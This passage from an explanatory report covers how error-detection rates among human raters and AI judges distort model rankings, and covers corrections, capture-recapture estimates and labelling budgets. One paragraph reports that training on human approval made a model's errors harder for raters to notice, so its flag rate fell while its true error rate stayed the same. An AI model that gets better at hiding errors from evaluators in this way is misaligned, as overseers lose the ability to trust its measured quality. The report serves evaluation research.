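| Observed flag rate | 14% | 8.75% |
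| Corrected with each model's own detection rate | 20% | 25% |
| Corrected with a shared detection rate of 35% | 30% | 12.5% |

Model B is worse but looks much better. A smaller difference in subtlety would also reverse the ranking, since B would look better as long as raters noticed fewer than 41% of its errors.

Testing more outputs makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. With 1,000 outputs from each model, the gap between the flag rates is almost four times its standard error, and with 10,000 it is about twelve times. Changing the aggregation rule doesn't help much either. A majority vote of three raters flags 10.6% of A's outputs and 3.1% of B's. Rejecting every output that any rater flags rejects 28.9% of A's and 22.9% of B's. Even a perfect adjudicator who rules on the flags of three raters would confirm errors in 17.5% of A's outputs and 12.2% of B's. Ranking the models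 correctly would take eight raters per output, with the same perfect adjudicator ruling on their flags.

In the last row of the table, the developer measures one detection rate and applies it to both models. The formula then subtracts the same number from both flag rates and divides both results by the same number. This widens the gap between the models, here from 5.25 points to 17.5, but can never change their order.

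Training on human approval can create such a difference between two versions of one model. In one of Wen and colleagues' disputed experiments, the detection rate fell from 53.3% to 29.8% after this training. At those rates, if raters also flagged 5% of correct outputs, the flag rate of a model whose true error rate stayed at 20% would fall from 14.7% to 10%. The developer would conclude that training had removed about a third of the errors.

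#### A reversal with real models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind with AI judges. The language models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro. This test has known answers, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the models' true accuracy. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows Gemma's lead as estimated with each of two judges.

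| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with each model's own rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its confidence intervals excluded zero. Using each model's own rates removed the false certainty but left intervals too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

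The judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's *J*, which equals *s* − *f*. For Mistral Large, *J* was 0.094 on Gemma's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's. Dividing by 0.094 magnifies every inaccuracy more than tenfold. The raw verdicts also understated Gemma's accuracy, so the judges must have rejected more of its correct answers than they accepted of its wrong ones. The rates of false flags and missed errors can therefore both differ between models, and a developer has to measure both for each model.

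PPI++ (prediction-powered inference) bases its estimate on a human-checked sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine that estimate, giving them little weight when the judge is poor. It was the only one of these methods to put Gemma ahead, though its estimate of the lead was about three times too large.

The mathematics questions were easier for the judges, and the two models were almost equally accurate on them, with a true difference of 0.3 points. Yet the raw verdicts and the shared correction both showed a clear lead for Qwen. This happened even though the judges' ability had not differed significantly between the models, so Fiedler treats a significant difference as a warning against sharing error rates, but does not treat a non-significant one as enough to justify sharing them.

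These judges were AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to human raters. Human raters' results are harder to correct because few tasks have an answer key, and gold items tend to under-represent hidden errors. If raters catch 40% of model B's known errors but only 20% of all its errors, the correction gives an error rate of 10.7% when the true rate is 25%, and model B still looks better than model A.

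### Capture–recapture

The overlap between the errors that different raters find gives another estimate of how many they missed, and it requires no gold items. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. The proportion of marked fish in the second batch is an estimate of the proportion of the lake's fish that were in the first.

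Suppose one rater finds 12 errors in a set of outputs and another finds 10, with 4 errors on both lists. The first rater found 4 of the second rater's 10 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 40%. If 12 errors are 40% of the total, the total is 30. In general,

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two raters found and *m* is the number that both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 errors, so about 12 remain that nobody flagged.

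This method can correct the ranking reversal. If two raters check 1,000 outputs from model A and each finds about 100 of its 200 errors, with about 50 found by both, the estimate is 100 × 100/50 = 200. If each finds about 50 of model B's 250 errors, with only 10 found by both, the estimate is 50 × 50/10 = 250. The raters found fewer errors in B's outputs, but B's estimate is higher because the small overlap between their lists implies that they missed more.

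*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method needs the number of defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both. The developer has to record these counts and have each rater say which error they mean, since two raters may flag the same output for different reasons.

Someone should remove mistaken flags before doing the calculation. If each rater raised two mistaken flags that the other did not, removing them shortens the lists from 12 and 10 to 10 and 8, and the estimate falls from 30 to 20. Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. With the original lists, it would be 40 if the raters shared 3 errors instead of 4, and 24 if they shared 5.

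#### Errors of unequal difficulty

The calculation assumes that a rater is equally likely to find each error. When some errors are easier to notice, both raters tend to find those, so their lists overlap more and the raters look more thorough than they are.

Take 100 errors with the earlier even mix of noticeable ones (detection rate 0.55) and hidden ones (0.05). Each rater finds about 30. Both find about 15.25, nearly all of them noticeable, so the estimate is 30 × 30/15.25 ≈ 59. It leaves out 41 of the 100 errors. For two equally able raters,

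estimated total ≈ true total × (average detection rate)² / average of (detection rate)².

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so unequal difficulty always lowers the estimate. An error that no rater could notice appears on neither list, so the estimate excludes it.

Unequal difficulty can also bring back the ranking reversal. If raters notice half of B's errors with probability 0.35 and the other half with probability 0.05, the average is still 0.20, but the estimate for B falls from 250 to 160, so A looks worse again.

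A developer could sort errors by type and estimate the total for each type separately. In the example with 100 errors, this would give the right total of 50 for each half. However, both raters would find the same hidden error only about once in eight such sets, so estimating the hidden half would need far more data.

The estimate can also be too high if raters specialise. Suppose one rater is good at spotting errors in numbers but bad at spotting them in citations, the other is the reverse, and half of the errors are of each kind. With the same two probabilities, each rater still finds 30 errors, but they have fewer than 3 in common, so the estimate is over 300. It is therefore safe to treat the estimate as a minimum only if the raters find the same errors easy.

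### How to spend a labelling budget

Capture–recapture needs at least two ratings of each output, whereas the simple correction can use just one. A developer who can afford 3,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 3,000 outputs or three people rate each of 1,000. Researchers seem to disagree about which is better, mostly because they have asked different questions.

#### The case for one label per item

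Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to compare two binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, such as outputs with and without errors. They proved that, with a large enough labelling budget, collecting one label on each of many items identifies the better classifier more reliably than taking a majority vote of several labels on each of fewer items.

A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let *q* be the probability that a label is correct, and let ε be the better classifier's true lead in accuracy. On average, each labelled item gives it a measured lead of (2*q* − 1)ε. Taking a majority vote of three labels multiplies this lead by

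1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*),

which is less than 1.5 for any *q* above one half. Spending the same labels on three times as many items instead makes the lead stand out from random variation √3 ≈ 1.73 times as clearly. The extra items are worth more than the cleaner labels.

The full proof needs stronger mathematics, because this argument compares only rough bounds. Dorner and Hardt also checked almost five billion combinations of settings, including small budgets, and found no genuine exception. Their result depends on several assumptions:

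- On every item, a rater is more likely to be right than wrong.
- Labels are at least as accurate on items where only the better classifier is right as on items where only the worse one is right, and differences in difficulty don't favour the better classifier's mistakes.
- The correct label is the one that most of the whole population of raters would give.
- New items cost little compared with labels.

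They exempt projects whose aim is to measure an error rate precisely, as opposed to ranking classifiers.

The first assumption fails when raters miss most errors. Suppose a developer compares two automatic error detectors on the outputs from the worked example. One, the working detector, flags 70% of erroneous outputs and 5% of sound ones. The other, the silent detector, never flags anything. The table shows the share of outputs on which each detector agrees with different kinds of label.

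| Labels | Working detector | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| One rater | 80.8% | 90.0% |
| Majority of three | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Any flag from three | 77.0% | 75.5% |
| Any flag from three, checked by a perfect adjudicator | 87.3% | 86.9% |

The silent detector ranks first when each item has one label, and adding more items makes that result more certain. Taking a majority vote of three raters widens its lead. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that larger panels are not guaranteed to be a more reliable standard. Here, three ratings per item are worth their cost only if the developer counts an item as an error whenever at least one rater flags it.

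The third assumption avoids this problem by defining the correct label as whatever most people would say. Under that definition, an overdose that 70% of raters overlook is not an error, and the silent detector is the better one. Dorner and Hardt's theorem still holds, but it is then about which detector better predicts what most people would say. They recommend collecting several labels on a small sample before a project begins, then adjusting the instructions and the choice of raters until labels are usually right. For subtle errors, that preparation matters more than how the developer later divides the budget.

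*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that human evaluations with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than those with two ratings on half as many documents. This supports using single ratings, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong. In the example of models A and B, a large study with single ratings would rank the worse model first nearly every time.

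#### The case for ten or more raters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated comparisons between models using several datasets in which many people had rated the same items. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for a reliable comparison on at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

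Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The best balance between the two depended on the measure. For measuring how often a model matches the majority vote, adding items helps more than adding raters, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. Adding raters helps when the measure compares the model with the whole spread of opinion, so that a 6–4 split counts differently from a 10–0 vote.

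Related studies support even larger panels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible within a fixed budget. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 on a set of social media comments.

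These researchers mostly used judgements of toxicity, safety and offensiveness, where the aim is to measure the spread of opinion. They count a result as reliable if another study would repeat it. Their standard of correctness is what people say, so their simulations include no minority of raters who are right when the majority is wrong. A developer therefore can't use the simulations to work out how many raters it takes to find an error such as a wrong dose.

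Their advice to keep the whole spread of ratings is still useful for subtle errors. With ten raters like those in the worked example, six or more will flag an erroneous output only about 5% of the time, so a majority label makes almost no use of the extra ratings. But on average three in ten raters flag an erroneous output and only one in twenty flag a sound one, and recording how many raters flagged each output preserves that difference.

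The answer format also affects how many raters a project needs. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, tried to predict how a population would answer questions about social attitudes. A trained prediction method needed about 44% fewer people than simple averaging when answers were on a five-point scale, but almost as many when they were yes or no. Their data were opinions, so the reduction may not carry over to finding errors.

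#### Dividing the budget

A developer can combine the two approaches by collecting one rating on each of most outputs to measure the flag rate. To measure *s* and *f*, the developer also collects many ratings, with adjudication, on each output in a small random sample from each model.

Suppose the developer collects 3,000 ratings for each of models A and B, with one rater for each of 2,000 outputs and ten raters for each of another 100. The 100 outputs with ten raters would contain about 20 errors for A and 25 for B. That is enough to show that raters notice about half of A's errors and far fewer of B's, so the raw ranking is unreliable. The true ranking would remain uncertain, because the corrected difference would have a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points and the real difference is only 5. If the developer instead used one rater for each of 3,000 outputs, the results would clearly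 rank the models in the wrong order.

### Rating indeterminacy

A panel's labels can mislead an evaluation even when no rater has missed anything. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what they call *rating indeterminacy*, where one person may consider more than one rating of an item reasonable. This differs from disagreement between raters because a single rater can experience it. For instance, the medical answer that omits a rare side effect may be an error on a strict reading of the instructions and acceptable on a looser one.

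Most rating forms make the rater choose one option even when more than one is defensible. Suppose a rater and an AI judge would both accept either "error" or "no error" for an answer. If the rater chooses "no error" and the judge outputs "error", the developer records a disagreement, even though both would accept the same labels. A worse judge that detected no problem at all would be scored as agreeing with the rater.

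Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a *response set*, which is every option the rater considers reasonable. They prove that nobody can work out the response sets from single choices unless the form includes instructions for when several options seem right. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option defined as "both answers are reasonable" is enough.

They tested how much this matters with eight commercial language models as judges on eleven rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single choices. Measured against response sets, it was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching people's decisions about what to filter out. Mistral Small was the best judge by that standard, but the usual method had ranked it seventh of eight.

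The response sets for people were partly hypothetical. Because the existing data contained only single choices, Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose one option would also have accepted the other. They could measure this rate for the AI judges, and on a task about fluent writing it ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. If people and judges resolve doubtful cases in the same way, the usual method does less harm. A sample of 100 items for which people give both a single choice and a response set would be enough to check whether they do. In the experiments, using such a sample to correct the rest of the data worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

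Response sets would help a developer interested in subtle errors to separate two kinds of approval. A rater who noticed the missing side effect and let it pass would mark both options, while one who never thought of it would mark only "no error". Response sets would not help with the tenfold overdose, because the two raters who found that dose plausible would mark "no error" on either form.
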